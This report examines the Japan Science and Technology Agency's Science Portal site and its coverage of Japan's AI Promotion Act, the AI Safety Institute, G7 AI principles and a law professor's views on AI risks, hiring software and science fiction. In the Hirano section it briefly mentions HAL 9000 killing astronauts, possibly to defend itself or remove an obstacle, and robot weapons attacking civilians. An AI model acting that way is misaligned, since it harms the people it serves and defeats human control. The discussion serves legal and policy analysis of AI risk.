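# Science Portal, the Japan Science and Technology Agency's news site, on AI safety and regulation

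## Who publishes Science Portal and how its articles reach readers

Science Portal (サイエンスポータル) is a Japanese-language website of news and features on science, technology and science policy. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national agency that distributes research funding for the Japanese government, publishes the site. Much of its coverage is about university research, but it also covers the politics and risks of artificial intelligence, including the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which supports safety testing of AI systems. JST also publishes English translations of some articles on another of its sites, Science Japan.

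### From directory to news site

JST opened Science Portal in June 2006 as a one-stop service for its own information and that of other institutions and ministries. At first it was as much a directory as a publication, with news, press releases from research institutes, government offices and universities, a calendar of conferences and symposia, a guide to useful databases, and notices of open grants. A sister site, Science Links Japan, gave readers abroad links to Japanese sources, mainly those available in English, sorted by category. A committee chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a former president of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reviewed the portal's contents and functions.

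The site's own journalism now comes first, but much of the directory survives, and the menu still leads to outside press releases, a news search, overseas news, magazines, events, funding calls and a collection of links. Short news items have one section and longer pieces have another, which is divided into reviews, reports, interviews, opinion and Science Window, a separate JST publication. The site also has a video channel and keeps a page for a video news programme from the 2010s. Articles fall under ten subjects, from biology to "science and society". Four special collections cover long lives, the future of universities, start-ups and the prospects of Japanese AI.

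Science Portal's usual news items have little to do with government. On 4 November 2026, for example, the site published *ゆでてもガリガリなサトイモを検出 2つの近赤外光で 愛媛大* (2026), about taro that stays hard however long it is boiled. A group at Ehime University had found a way to detect such taro with two wavelengths of near-infrared light. The method is right about 70% of the time. Workers have done this job by eye and by hand.

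### The agency behind the site

JST is ten years older than Science Portal. It was formed in October 1996 by the merger of the Japan Information Center of Science and Technology and the Research Development Corporation of Japan, according to its twentieth-anniversary book (JST, 2017). Its origins in an information centre help to explain why a research funder runs a news site. In an early outline of its work, *科学技術振興機構の使命および業務*, JST listed circulating scientific information and promoting scientific literacy alongside basic research and the transfer of technology to industry.

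JST has been a national research and development agency since April 2015, after an earlier change of legal form in 2003. Such agencies are separate from the ministries, but a minister sets their goals for several years at a time and grades the results. JST's goals and grades come from the minister of education, culture, sports, science and technology (MEXT). MEXT (2022) lists the agency under its Science and Technology Policy Bureau and describes how it is reviewed, starting with a self-assessment. In July 2022 a ministry panel questioned JST's president, directors, auditors and staff about their self-assessment for fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and it met again eleven days later to discuss the minister's draft evaluation. JST is also reviewed every year, and it posts its own reports and the minister's evaluations on a public page, *機構の評価に関する情報*.

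JST earns good marks largely for carrying out government plans. MEXT (2025) commended its research programme on technologies important to economic security. In that programme, JST had strengthened its management, selected projects and started work under two "visions" that the government adopted in 2022 and 2023. MEXT also gave JST's senior staff high marks for science diplomacy, which involved meeting important figures and institutions in countries that matter to Japan's foreign relations.

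JST is open about this closeness. Its early outline described its mission as being the core implementing body of the Science and Technology Basic Plan, the government's multi-year research programme. A JST notice from September 2026, *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE） 新規採択課題の決定について* (2026), ends with a similar description of JST as an agency with a core role in advancing science, technology and innovation policy. So when Science Portal covers a government research policy, its publisher is often one of the bodies carrying it out.

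The Portal Division of JST's General Affairs Department runs the site, according to the JST job notice *総務部_ポータル課_専門員（ポータルサイトの運用管理担当）*. The division also runs a sister site on science and technology education. The new employee would arrange the yearly server maintenance contract, plan upgrades and manage the team that builds the article pages. JST pays for the site, and most of JST's income comes from the state.

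Science Portal has long been close to public relations in JST's organisation. The early outline lists the site under publicity and the dissemination of research results. JST's *Site Policy*, an older, undated page of terms, gives as its contact a department named for both public relations and Science Portal. Today the Public Relations Division and the Portal Division are both in General Affairs. The site therefore has no corporate existence apart from JST, unlike a newspaper with a separate publisher. The organisation chart doesn't show who decides what an article may contain, and press offices produce plenty of careful science writing.

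### A stake in AI

JST also has a direct interest in AI, one of the subjects that Science Portal reports on. The September 2026 notice announces the first projects of ARiSE ("AI to Redesign Scientific Exploration"), a JST programme that pays researchers to use AI in scientific work. ARiSE is the flagship of a strategy for AI in science that MEXT adopted on 31 March 2026.

JST took proposals from 12 May to 30 June. Researchers could either address one of several strategic targets, which are fields where Japan hopes to make the most of its strengths, or propose international and cross-disciplinary work. Programme officers and 82 advisers then read the applications, held interviews and chose 31 of the 203 projects, or about 15%.

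| Part of ARiSE | Applications | Projects chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic target 1-1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic target 1-2 | 3 | 1 |
| Strategic target 1-3 | 22 | 4 |
| Strategic target 2 | 35 | 4 |
| Strategic target 3 | 9 | 2 |
| International and cross-disciplinary | 133 | 19 |
| Total | 203 | 31 |

Competition was very uneven. Target 1-1 drew a single proposal, which won, while target 2 turned away 31 of 35.

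ARiSE is about using AI in laboratories, and its future does not obviously depend on how strictly Japan regulates AI companies. JST's interest in AI is more general. It has promised its ministry that AI will make Japanese science more productive, and it will have to account for the result in its reviews. Readers of Science Portal's articles on AI should know that the publisher has money and reputation at stake in the technology.

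### How an article comes about

Science Portal's *ワクチン陰謀論 信じる人に正しい情報流しても是正効果薄い 立正大* (2026) reports that correct information does little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines. The study, by Rissho University professor Hitoshi Yamamoto and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* on 3 August, and the university announced it on 5 August. Science Portal published its article 37 days later, on 11 September, with links at the end to the press release and the paper.

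The article describes the study in detail. The researchers surveyed people online five times between April 2020 and April 2024 and analysed the answers of the 600 who responded every time, 431 men and 169 women. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the media, how far they had cooperated with calls to stay at home, and whether they believed two theories. Few believed that the vaccines contained microchips, but milder belief that the government and drug makers were hiding information was more common. People who distrusted newspapers and television, or spent little time with them, were more inclined to believe. The researchers could not directly confirm the popular idea that social media had swayed people.

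The article quotes Yamamoto on why he took up the question and what he makes of the answer, but doesn't make clear whether he spoke to the site's own reporter. It adds that even the smallest semiconductor would be hard to get through the needle used for the injection. It answers the theory of hidden information by pointing out that the vaccines have official approval and that the health ministry supplies the same information on their ingredients as for other medicines. That is true, but it won't do much to persuade someone who distrusts the ministry. The article also includes a remark that, with AI and social media now so widespread, people in the next pandemic may receive only information that suits what they already think.

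The article's main claim goes beyond the evidence it describes. The surveys link distrust of the media with belief in conspiracies, but the article mentions no test of how corrections affect believers. It still concludes that the case for better public information has no scientific support. This fault is common in science news and is a reason to click through to the paper.

Credits appear in small type and at the end of articles. A caption names Yamamoto as the provider of a graph, and the closing paragraph names the funder, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, which is a separate agency from JST. Readers of an article about AI research can check the closing lines to see whether JST itself paid for the work. The vaccine article has no reporter's name at the top, and the job notice covers building pages, not commissioning or writing them. Neither shows whether staff or freelance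 journalists wrote a given piece.

### Into English

JST launched Science Japan in 2021. Science Japan's *About Us* page describes it as an online magazine of science and technology news from Japan and lists JST's Asia and Pacific Research Center as its contact address. A Science Portal article that appears in English has therefore passed from one part of JST to another. Science Japan has sections for latest news, featured stories, and interviews and opinions, and also offers publications from other public research bodies, such as the space agency JAXA.

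The translated articles share the site with material from elsewhere, including items from Kyodo News, a Japanese news agency independent of JST. Science Japan's list of featured stories for 2024 gives dates and headlines but does not distinguish stories by source. A piece on the G7's plan to give up coal power appears near one on a JST symposium about Japan's declining research strength, with no source beside either. Readers have to open an item and look for a credit. In Science Japan's *Unique achievements in metagenomic analysis* (2021), for example, a line under the headline and date explains that the text is adapted from a roundtable discussion at Tokai University, originally in Japanese.

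Articles credited to Kyodo were reported outside JST, while those credited to Science Portal were published by JST in both the original and the English version. If the credit is missing or unclear, the most reliable check is to look for the Japanese article on Science Portal, where news page addresses include the publication date.

Kyodo's name can also mislead in the other direction. The press release link under the vaccine article is labelled "Kyodo News PRwire", a service that distributes press releases for paying clients. The link leads to Rissho University's own announcement, which may not have involved any Kyodo journalist.

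### Reposting and the fine print

Articles also reach readers through other Japanese-language sites. Lab BRAINS, a commercial site for researchers and engineers, lists two teasers that match Science Portal's two-part interview with Hirano, a specialist in AI and law. They appear among items on the Hayabusa2 space probe and the risk of a great earthquake in Tokyo. The teasers name no source, so readers scrolling past would have no reason to connect them with a government agency.

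JST's *Site Policy* (2023) sets the rules for such reuse across all of the agency's websites. Anyone may use the contents for education, research or the press if they credit JST as the source and give the content's name, its web address and a date. Business or commercial use needs prior permission from the Public Relations Division. The general permission excludes material that belongs to others, which presumably includes Yamamoto's graph.

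JST promises in the policy to take "all possible measures" to ensure accuracy, but it "does not guarantee the truthfulness, accuracy, reliability, and usefulness" of what it publishes. It may also change or remove contents without notice. The policy contains no editorial rules, such as rules on corrections or coverage of JST's own programmes, but individual JST services can have their own terms, which take precedence.

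## Its reporting on Japan's AI law, safety institute and international rules

The main evidence for how JST's sites have covered Japan's AI rules is five English-language articles on Science Japan. Science Portal first published two of them, a feature about the G7's principles for AI and an interview about the AI Promotion Act. Two others came from The Science News, a Japanese newspaper about science, and one came from Kyodo News. English searches of Science Japan find articles that Japanese searches of Science Portal miss. The three outside articles show what JST chose to give its foreign readers, but not how Science Portal's own writers work.

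### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's government had been discussing AI rules for about two years before it had a law. On 28 June 2023 Science Japan carried The Science News' *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), about a new panel advising the government. The panel considered options from legal enforcement to guidelines and self-regulation. One view was that arguing for either extreme was unproductive, and another was that regulations might fall behind the technology. The article doesn't attribute these opinions to particular members and quotes only the prime minister, Fumio Kishida. It also reports that developers may in principle train AI on protected works without permission, but that people who upload AI images resembling existing works may be breaking the law.

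According to Science Portal's *The AI Act* (2026), the Cabinet Office set up a study group on legislation in the summer of 2024, after opinion polls found many people worried about AI. The group's interim report led to a bill, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May 2025. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on a basic plan and a headquarters for AI policy followed on 1 September.

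The Act mainly sets out what the government must do. The prime minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, with the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister as deputies and all the other ministers as members. The headquarters drafts the basic plan, which the prime minister puts to the Cabinet. The government must also promote research, give researchers and companies wider access to large computers and data sets, train specialists, and write guidelines in line with international norms.

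The Act relies mostly on two articles to protect people from harm. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, considers how to respond, and gives guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures. They should also try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. The Act contains no penalties.

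The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* describes the Act as working alongside existing laws. For example, if a company's hiring software rejected women because they had taken maternity leave, the government could investigate and advise the company to change the practice. If the company refused, officials would have to find a remedy in another law, such as employment law. The *Outline* lists Japan's slow progress in AI as the first reason for legislating, ahead of public concern. It also states the aim of making Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

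Two less prominent articles of the AI law concern bodies like JST. Article 15 requires the government to step up education and public relations about AI to improve citizens' understanding of it. Article 25 allows the headquarters to ask incorporated administrative agencies, the legal category that includes JST, for documents, opinions and other help. Neither article gives the government a role in deciding what Science Portal publishes, but JST's sites do report on a headquarters that can ask JST for help.

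### Kyodo's report and the text of the law

Science Japan carried Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) on 30 May 2025, two days after the vote. The report is five sentences long and has no byline or quotations. Readers can check each claim against the law's full English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in the government's database of translated laws.

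| Kyodo's report | The Act |
|---|---|
| Parliament enacted the law on Wednesday, 28 May | Correct; the Cabinet Office gives the same date |
| The law promotes safe AI and addresses risks such as misinformation and disinformation | The purpose is to promote AI research and use. The named risks are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, followed by a general phrase for other harms (Articles 1 and 3) |
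| The government can require businesses to cooperate in investigations into misuse | Businesses must cooperate with government measures, which include studying harmful cases, but the Act has no means of enforcing this (Articles 7 and 16) |
| There are no penalties | Correct |
| The government can advise businesses and warn the public | The government gives guidance, advice and information; the text has no specific power to issue public warnings (Article 16) |
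| The law reflects global rule-making, including the EU's law of 2024 | Guidelines must follow international norms, and Japan must help to write those norms; the text does not mention the EU (Articles 13 and 17) |
| A task force under the prime minister will decide AI policy | A headquarters under the prime minister drafts the basic plan, and the Cabinet decides on it (Articles 18 to 24) |
| Guidelines will follow for companies and users | Correct in substance; the guidelines also cover research (Article 13) |

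Most of the report is accurate, but its emphasis is misleading. Kyodo used "safe" in both the headline and the first sentence. Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the English text of the Act, which usually uses "appropriate" instead. The Act also doesn't mention misinformation, Kyodo's only example of a risk, though its general phrase about other harms would cover it. False information had been part of the Japanese debate since at least 2023, so Kyodo may have taken the example from that debate.

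The claim that the government can "require" cooperation is the most open to misreading. Article 7 uses "must" for businesses' cooperation and only "endeavor" for their use of AI, but the government told the Diet that cooperation was a best-efforts duty, not an enforceable one. Kyodo mentioned the lack of penalties in the same sentence as the claim, which corrects much of the wrong impression. The claim about warning the public is closer to the Cabinet Office's outline, which lists "announcement to business operators and citizens", than to the Act itself.

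The report's omissions are more serious. Readers would take the Act for a mild safety law and wouldn't learn that much of it is about research, computing facilities, skilled workers and Japan's competitiveness, or that it encourages businesses to use more AI. Even in a five-sentence report, a sentence on promoting AI would have given a truer picture. JST added no comment of its own.

### Guidelines and plans

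On 16 October 2025, Science Japan published The Science News' *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025). Kiuchi, the science minister and first minister for AI, is the only person quoted, and his statement takes up most of the article. He stressed economic growth and competitiveness and asked for an adequate budget. He also said that officials had already begun preliminary inquiries into the use of AI in hiring and into sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of people). The inquiries are an early example of the work Article 16 describes, but the news story doesn't explain what officials could do with the results or mention the law's lack of penalties.

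It was also out of date by the time it appeared in English. It reported Kiuchi's promise to convene the headquarters as soon as possible, but Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had already held the first meeting on 12 September, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2025).

The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025 to ensure that people research, develop and use AI appropriately. MEXT included them in the papers for the first meeting of its AI for Science committee on 9 February 2026, some weeks before it adopted the strategy behind JST's ARiSE programme. The guidelines therefore matter to scientists and their funders as well as to AI companies.

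Four days after the guidelines, the Cabinet approved the first basic plan. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) is subtitled "'Japan Rebooted' through 'Trustworthy AI'" and opens with the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. Its measures fall into four groups: using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it. On 10 December, Science Japan had carried a report on the draft, Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025). About 25% of individuals used generative AI in fiscal 2024. The government wanted to raise this first to 50% and eventually to 80%, and to attract 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) of private investment.

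Kyodo called the draft plan "guidelines". Readers of Science Japan could easily misunderstand this, because the word could equally mean the guidelines of 19 December or the advice for AI businesses that the government had drafted two years earlier. Only the basic plan contains the 80% target.

The Cabinet Office (2026) published the second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, the day the Cabinet approved it. The Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had held the headquarters' fifth meeting four days earlier. *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, highlights the faster spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The government also wants to avoid depending on particular suppliers or countries, and to make AI more reliable through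 technical and institutional measures. The plan keeps governance as one of its four groups of measures.

No Science Portal article about the guidelines or either plan can be found. The site's interview about the Act appeared in English almost seven weeks after the second plan, but its first part mentions neither plan.

### Criticism of the Act

That interview, published on 31 August 2026, explains the Act more fully than the other four articles do. Nobuyo Takiyama wrote it for Science Portal's editorial office. The only person interviewed is Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University who sat on the study group whose proposals led to the Act. Science Portal discloses his role in the group.

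The interview is more explicit than the Kyodo report about how little the Act can force anyone to do. Takiyama explains that the government can investigate, consider countermeasures and give guidance, but that companies' duty to cooperate is not enforceable. Takiyama also reports that critics in the Diet thought the duties too weak, without naming them or quoting their arguments. Hirano immediately replies that it is hard to justify penalties for problems that have not yet happened. The Kyodo report mentioned the lack of penalties but not any objections to it.

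Keita Nakayama of Waseda University uses the Act as a case study of underlying problems in Japan's science and technology law in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025). In *A study on the design of legal standardization to address complex uncertainties* (2026), Nakayama separates "risk" from "uncertainty" in AI and looks for the main problems in how Japanese law and administration deal with uncertainty. Usually, "risk" refers to dangers whose likelihood people can estimate, and "uncertainty" to those they can't.

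The Act may therefore be weaker against new kinds of danger, because officials have no past cases of harm to learn from under Article 16. The same article does let them follow trends in research, which might give some warning.

Kyodo and The Science News could not have reported Nakayama's criticism, since their articles came first. Science Portal's interview presents uncertainty as a reason for restraint, on the grounds that many of AI's risks are still speculative and lawmakers lack the facts to justify strict rules. Someone worried about severe or irreversible harm could conclude instead that waiting for the facts is dangerous. The interviewer didn't raise this objection with Hirano in the first part of the interview.

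### The AI Safety Institute

The government launched AISI on 14 February 2024 to study how to evaluate the safety of AI, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. AISI's office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which, like JST, is an incorporated administrative agency. Ten ministries and other central government offices, with the Cabinet Office at the centre, work with five government-affiliated bodies to support AISI.

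In *AI 規制について* (2024), AISI's deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, explained that the institute gives technical support to the parts of government that decide on rules and is not itself a regulator. It had 25 or 26 staff in July 2024, compared with about 60 at the EU's AI Office and 30 to 40 at similar bodies elsewhere. According to his slides from the same talk, *AIと規制について* (2024), AISI studies testing methods, helps to draft standards, shares news of safety work among Japanese companies and universities, and cooperates with its counterparts abroad.

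The government named AISI the central institution for AI safety in Japan in an annual policy document, the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). The AI Promotion Act does not mention AISI. The government's first basic plan on AI later called for more staff at the institute, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan govt adopts 1st basic plan on AI*, and the second called for a larger role.

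The Act gives AISI no power to order a company to hand over a model for testing, so AISI depends on developers' goodwill. It has signed memoranda of cooperation with two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's list of activities, *活動(International)*, dates the Anthropic memorandum to 29 October 2025 and the OpenAI one to 29 May 2026, but does not give their terms. Cooperation could mean anything from exchanging research to testing new models before release, which have very different implications for safety. The list also records joint testing exercises, with reports on the second and third in July 2025.

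Of the five articles, only Science Portal's feature on the G7 mentions AISI, in one sentence about Kishida's plan to open it by January 2024. The translation, published on 15 February, one day after the launch, still described the institute as a plan. No Science Portal article can be found about AISI's launch, tests or agreements with the two companies.

Science Japan's featured stories from April 2024 to March 2025 include interviews with Shunichi Amari, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ren Ito, co-founder of the start-up Sakana AI, but no headline about AISI. This is only slight evidence about the site's coverage, because its headline lists can be incomplete. The policy headlines for the following year omit Kyodo's report on the AI Promotion Act, which the site did publish.

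### The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI summits

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. The Government of Japan (2024) says the process aims to make the most of AI while reducing the risks from advanced systems. In December 2023 the leaders endorsed a framework that included guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, both voluntary.

The G7 continued the process in 2024 by working on a way for developers to report how well they follow the code, and the reporting system started in 2025, according to a timeline by the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2026). Japan also started a Friends Group for governments outside the G7. Fifty-nine countries and regions had joined by November 2025, according to the communications ministry. The process is directly linked to the AI Promotion Act because the Act's guidelines must follow international norms. In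 August 2025 AISI reported on an event about the first company reports and how the process fitted with the Act.

Science Portal covered the December 2023 agreement in detail in a feature by Yoshitaka Uchijo, published in English as *Discussions advance toward coexistence with "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI"* (2024). Uchijo is a science journalist and a visiting editorial writer for Kyodo News, so a Science Portal credit does not always mean a JST employee wrote the piece.

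Uchijo's main point is that the principles apply to everyone involved with AI, from developers to users. The measures he describes include assessing risks, protecting personal data and intellectual property, and finding ways to mark AI-generated material. He says the principles are not binding and contrasts them with the EU's bill, which provided for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

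The feature relies heavily on official material. Government offices supplied the photographs of meetings and charts of the principles, and the news from Brussels came from Kyodo. Uchijo notes that education experts disagree about AI in schools, but he quotes no AI company and no independent expert on the G7 principles. He doesn't ask whether developers would follow a voluntary code if it cost them money. He admits that effective measures against misinformation are still lacking.

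Uchijo spends much of the second half of the article on deepfakes. His examples include a fake video of the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to lay down their weapons and another of Kishida making sexual remarks. He argues that only more advanced technology can counter such videos, and cites a detection method from the University of Tokyo. This is an odd claim in an article about rules, because the EU bill he has just described relies on legal penalties.

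The English version also once misdates the leaders' agreement to 6 June 2023, months before the ministers had finished their work, though it correctly gives 6 December in several other places. The error may come from the translation. A closing remark that 2023 "is soon ending" suggests that Uchijo wrote the piece about two months before foreign readers saw it.

The same feature briefly covers the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held in November 2023. Kishida took part online, and Japan, the United States, China and others agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to work together on AI's risks. No Science Portal article can be found about later summits, such as those in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. On 26 June 2025, Science Japan published an item saying that the G7 countries' science academies had called for joint AI research. The headline, in Science Japan's list of technology stories,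 also mentions the harmful effects of advanced technology.

Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters in December 2025 that "AI will dictate our national power", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She wants to hold a summit in Japan where officials and researchers from around the world would discuss AI's risks and other issues.

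## Its interviews and event reports on the risks of AI

Science Portal addresses the dangers of AI most directly in its two-part interview with Susumu Hirano, the Chuo University professor who sat on the study group behind the AI Promotion Act. The first part is mainly about the Act. The second, *Addressing the Challenge of AI Uncontrollability* (2026), appeared in English a day later, on 1 September, and covers robot weapons, secret algorithms and the use of AI in hiring.

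Both English headlines begin with "The AI Act", the short name the government uses for the Japanese law (AI法) in its official one-page summary. That wording fits only the first part, since Hirano mentions the law only once in the second. The Japanese originals can't be found, and their headlines may have referred more broadly to AI and law.

Hirano began his career at Fuji Heavy Industries, now Subaru, and later headed the legal department of the mobile phone company NTT Docomo. His early work was on product liability, the law on harm from faulty products, according to his Chuo University staff profile, *平野 晋 Susumu Hirano*. He wants to foresee the dangers of AI and protect people from them without stifling development. His many government posts have included vice-chair of the communications ministry's panel on AI networks and joint representative of Japan in the OECD's group of AI experts,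 according to *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), his slides for a university talk.

### AI that people cannot control

Hirano uses "uncontrollability" to mean that people can't reliably predict what an AI system will do. In the interview, he gives the example of a robot weapon that might attack civilians or friendly troops. Opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system acted as it did, makes this worse because engineers may not be able to correct a fault they can't trace.

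Hirano gives control only one short paragraph, less than a reader would expect from the headline. He introduces opacity as one of AI's "other" limitations, but the English text describes no earlier limitation, so an editor or translator may have cut a passage.

Hirano explains the idea better in his 2020 paper on soft law for general-purpose AI, *汎用AIのソフトローと〈法と文学〉*. Such AI could handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. He takes his examples from films. In *RoboCop*, a prototype security robot malfunctions at a board meeting and shoots a young executive. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills astronauts on a mission to Jupiter. Hirano notes that people disagree about whether HAL was removing an obstacle to the mission, defending itself, or struggling with contradictory orders. Engineers would need a different remedy in each case.

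Opacity also makes it hard for people to contest decisions about their lives. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with an algorithm called EVAAS and dismissed some of the lowest scorers. The vendor, SAS, treated the source code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, so nobody outside the company could reproduce a score or check it for mistakes. The teachers and their union sued, and the court saw a problem of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

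Hirano's slides link to an October 2017 news report about a settlement between the union and the district. The interview overstates this result as a court ruling that the district could no longer use the algorithm.

The slides also include a Michigan case that the interview leaves out. The state's unemployment agency used software to decide automatically whether claimants had committed fraud, and 93% of the decisions were wrong. An appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the officials to go ahead. The Michigan case is better evidence than the Houston one that such systems make mistakes, because secrecy in Houston kept the teachers from showing whether their scores were wrong.

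### Where Hirano would and would not use AI

Hirano became interested in hiring software after some of his students failed job interviews conducted by AI. They told him they didn't know why they had failed and could do nothing about it. He wondered why they accepted a machine's decision on something so important.

He is happy for AI to sort cucumbers by shape, or to judge whether a tennis ball is in or a baseball pitch is a strike. Machines do such work faster and more accurately than people, and they don't tire. He would be cautious about using AI for value judgments, including hiring and promotion, and for other decisions that affect people's lives or rights.

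One reason is that the available data may leave out what matters most. Hirano gives the example of the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, whose extraordinary statistics don't capture his leadership or his effect on teammates. Another reason is that nobody can properly test a hiring prediction, because companies don't know how rejected applicants would have performed over the next 30 years. Hirano therefore considers such predictions closer to fortune-telling than to science.

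His slides also include a tool that associated success at work with being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Data can contain such a correlation even if neither fact makes anyone better at a job.

Machines also handle context and discretion poorly. The slides give the example of an umpire who didn't penalise a pitcher for taking too long after Ohtani had reached 50 home runs and 50 stolen bases in a season. A more serious example is an old man carrying an AK-47 in a conflict zone, who may or may not be a fighter. That case is a useful answer to the idea, which Hirano discusses with his students, that robot soldiers might be more humane because they could recognise non-combatants more accurately.

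The point about untestable predictions also applies to human interviewers, because a manager who turns someone down never learns how that person would have done. Hirano's argument is a good reason to doubt vendors' claims of accuracy, but it doesn't show that people choose better. His case against the software is stronger on secrecy and misplaced trust. According to the slides, people wrongly think that AI is objective because it uses numbers, and that it has no prejudices.

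### Why he teaches with science fiction

Hirano uses *Blade Runner*, *RoboCop* and *2001* in a course on film and law. In the interview he says that he loves films and that students who have never seen these bring fresh ideas to them. In his paper he argues that lawmakers must foresee a future danger in some detail before they can protect people from it. Otherwise they can't think of a precaution, or can't justify paying for one. People find abstract dangers hard to take seriously, but a story makes them concrete. A student might memorise the phrase "lack of controllability" for an examination and understand it only after watching the robot shoot the executive in *RoboCop*.

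Hirano compares this to thought experiments in moral philosophy and to the invented cases that American law schools teach with. In the film *Elysium*, for example, robot police and a robot parole officer treat a factory worker harshly because of his criminal record from his youth. Hirano connects this to real complaints that software used in American sentencing and parole decisions discriminates against Black people.

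Japanese businesses disliked this approach. A task force of Keidanren, the country's main business federation, complained of warnings based on technology that nobody yet knew how to build. It feared that precautions would hold back useful AI, just as it believed rules on human embryonic stem cells had delayed Japanese research. The head of an AI start-up argued more carefully that because fiction is easy to discuss, it can draw attention away from the realistic risks, which people should examine through specific scenarios.

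Hirano's reply to Keidanren is weak. He points out that Keidanren quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the benefits of AI but left out famous people who had warned of its dangers, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. That shows Keidanren chose its authorities one-sidedly, but it doesn't settle whether the dangers are real. He answers the start-up by saying that the government panels he served on did not neglect realistic risks, and that their work contributed to international principles at the OECD and the G20.

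He also accepts that stories can create prejudice. Drawing on an American rule of evidence, he suggests that people use a story only if it does more to establish the point than to bias the audience. This would help with the start-up's objection, though someone would still have to judge how realistic each film is. *Elysium* passes this test more easily than most films because software similar to what it shows already exists.

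### Rules for dangers that have not happened yet

The argument about fiction was part of a dispute over what Japan's rules should cover. A communications ministry panel, which began work in 2016, was drafting voluntary guidelines for AI developers. A large international computer company wanted them to exclude general-purpose AI until it was clearly on the way, arguing that nobody knew what such AI would be like and that even voluntary rules could discourage research.

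The panel rejected this. Hirano said that excluding general-purpose AI would leave its developers free to ignore all nine of the draft's principles. Ohya, a legal philosopher from Keio University on the panel, argued that when uncertainty is great, the usual approach is to include a technology first and exempt it once its safety is confirmed. Members also worried that companies could escape the guidelines by calling their products general-purpose AI. Hirano thought that if they waited until the technology was almost ready, they would have to improvise, probably too late.

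That position is hard to reconcile with his Science Portal interview, in which he defends a law without penalties. He wants officials to apply existing laws first and find out where those laws fall short. Parliament could then amend the laws for particular industries, much as it turned the Equal Employment Opportunity Act from a mild law into a regulatory one.

The two views are compatible if voluntary rules are easy enough to adopt early and penalties should wait for evidence. But Hirano's warning about improvising also applies to penalties. In the interview, he answers that the government can use its investigations to prepare for emergencies, including AI that surpasses people and threatens humanity. However, investigations alone wouldn't give officials the power to stop a company.

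He is more open to regulating harms that are already visible. He says regulation is "entirely appropriate" if companies, even start-ups, can't provide hiring services of an acceptable standard. He compares start-ups to small family restaurants, which are as liable for food poisoning as large manufacturers are.

### The interviewer's questions

Nobuyo Takiyama makes eight short, friendly comments in the interview, five in the first part and three in the second. Some are questions: whether Hirano's students made him feel a sense of crisis, how Japan came to have the Act, and why he would not use AI lightly in decisions about people's lives. Takiyama's other comments just keep the conversation going, such as one that trade secrets also come into play.

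Takiyama doesn't challenge Hirano in any of the eight questions. The most obvious question Takiyama leaves out is why the study group did not propose specific rules on hiring software, which Hirano describes so unfavourably. Even if Hirano had answered that employment law should deal with it first, readers would have learned how he weighs a documented harm against the wish to avoid strict rules. Takiyama also doesn't ask about Hirano's dispute with business over general-purpose AI. The article therefore lacks his sharpest criticism of industry, and to a reader of the 2020 paper he seems milder in it than he is.

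Government policy comes up mostly in the first part, where Takiyama asks about it. In the second, Hirano himself brings up the government's principles for "human-centred" AI. The captions date the photographs of him to April 2026, three months before the Cabinet approved the second AI Basic Plan. In that plan, the government promises to actively and continually review Japan's AI rules, including the Act, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本のAI法制* (2026). Science Portal could have added a note about this to the English version, since Hirano predicts that stricter laws may follow.

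### Harari and the Nobel laureates

Other Science Portal articles about the risks of AI are hard to confirm. One possible example is a report on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's appearance at the University of Tokyo on 17 March 2025. A reposting site carries it, but no original can be found on Science Portal.

The event covered more than AI. Tokyo College's *The Role of Education and Science in the Digital Age* (2025) is about why mental, economic and political conditions seem to be getting worse even though people have more information and invest more in education and science than ever. One of the speakers was Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who works on AI governance.

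Another candidate is a feature that Science Japan published on 18 June 2025 about a gathering of Nobel laureates in Yokohama that March, though it is unclear whether Science Portal published it first. The Nobel Foundation organised the event with the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. The laureates discussed generative AI, what distinguishes people from robots, and advances in genetics (JST, 2025).

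### What JST's own researchers cover

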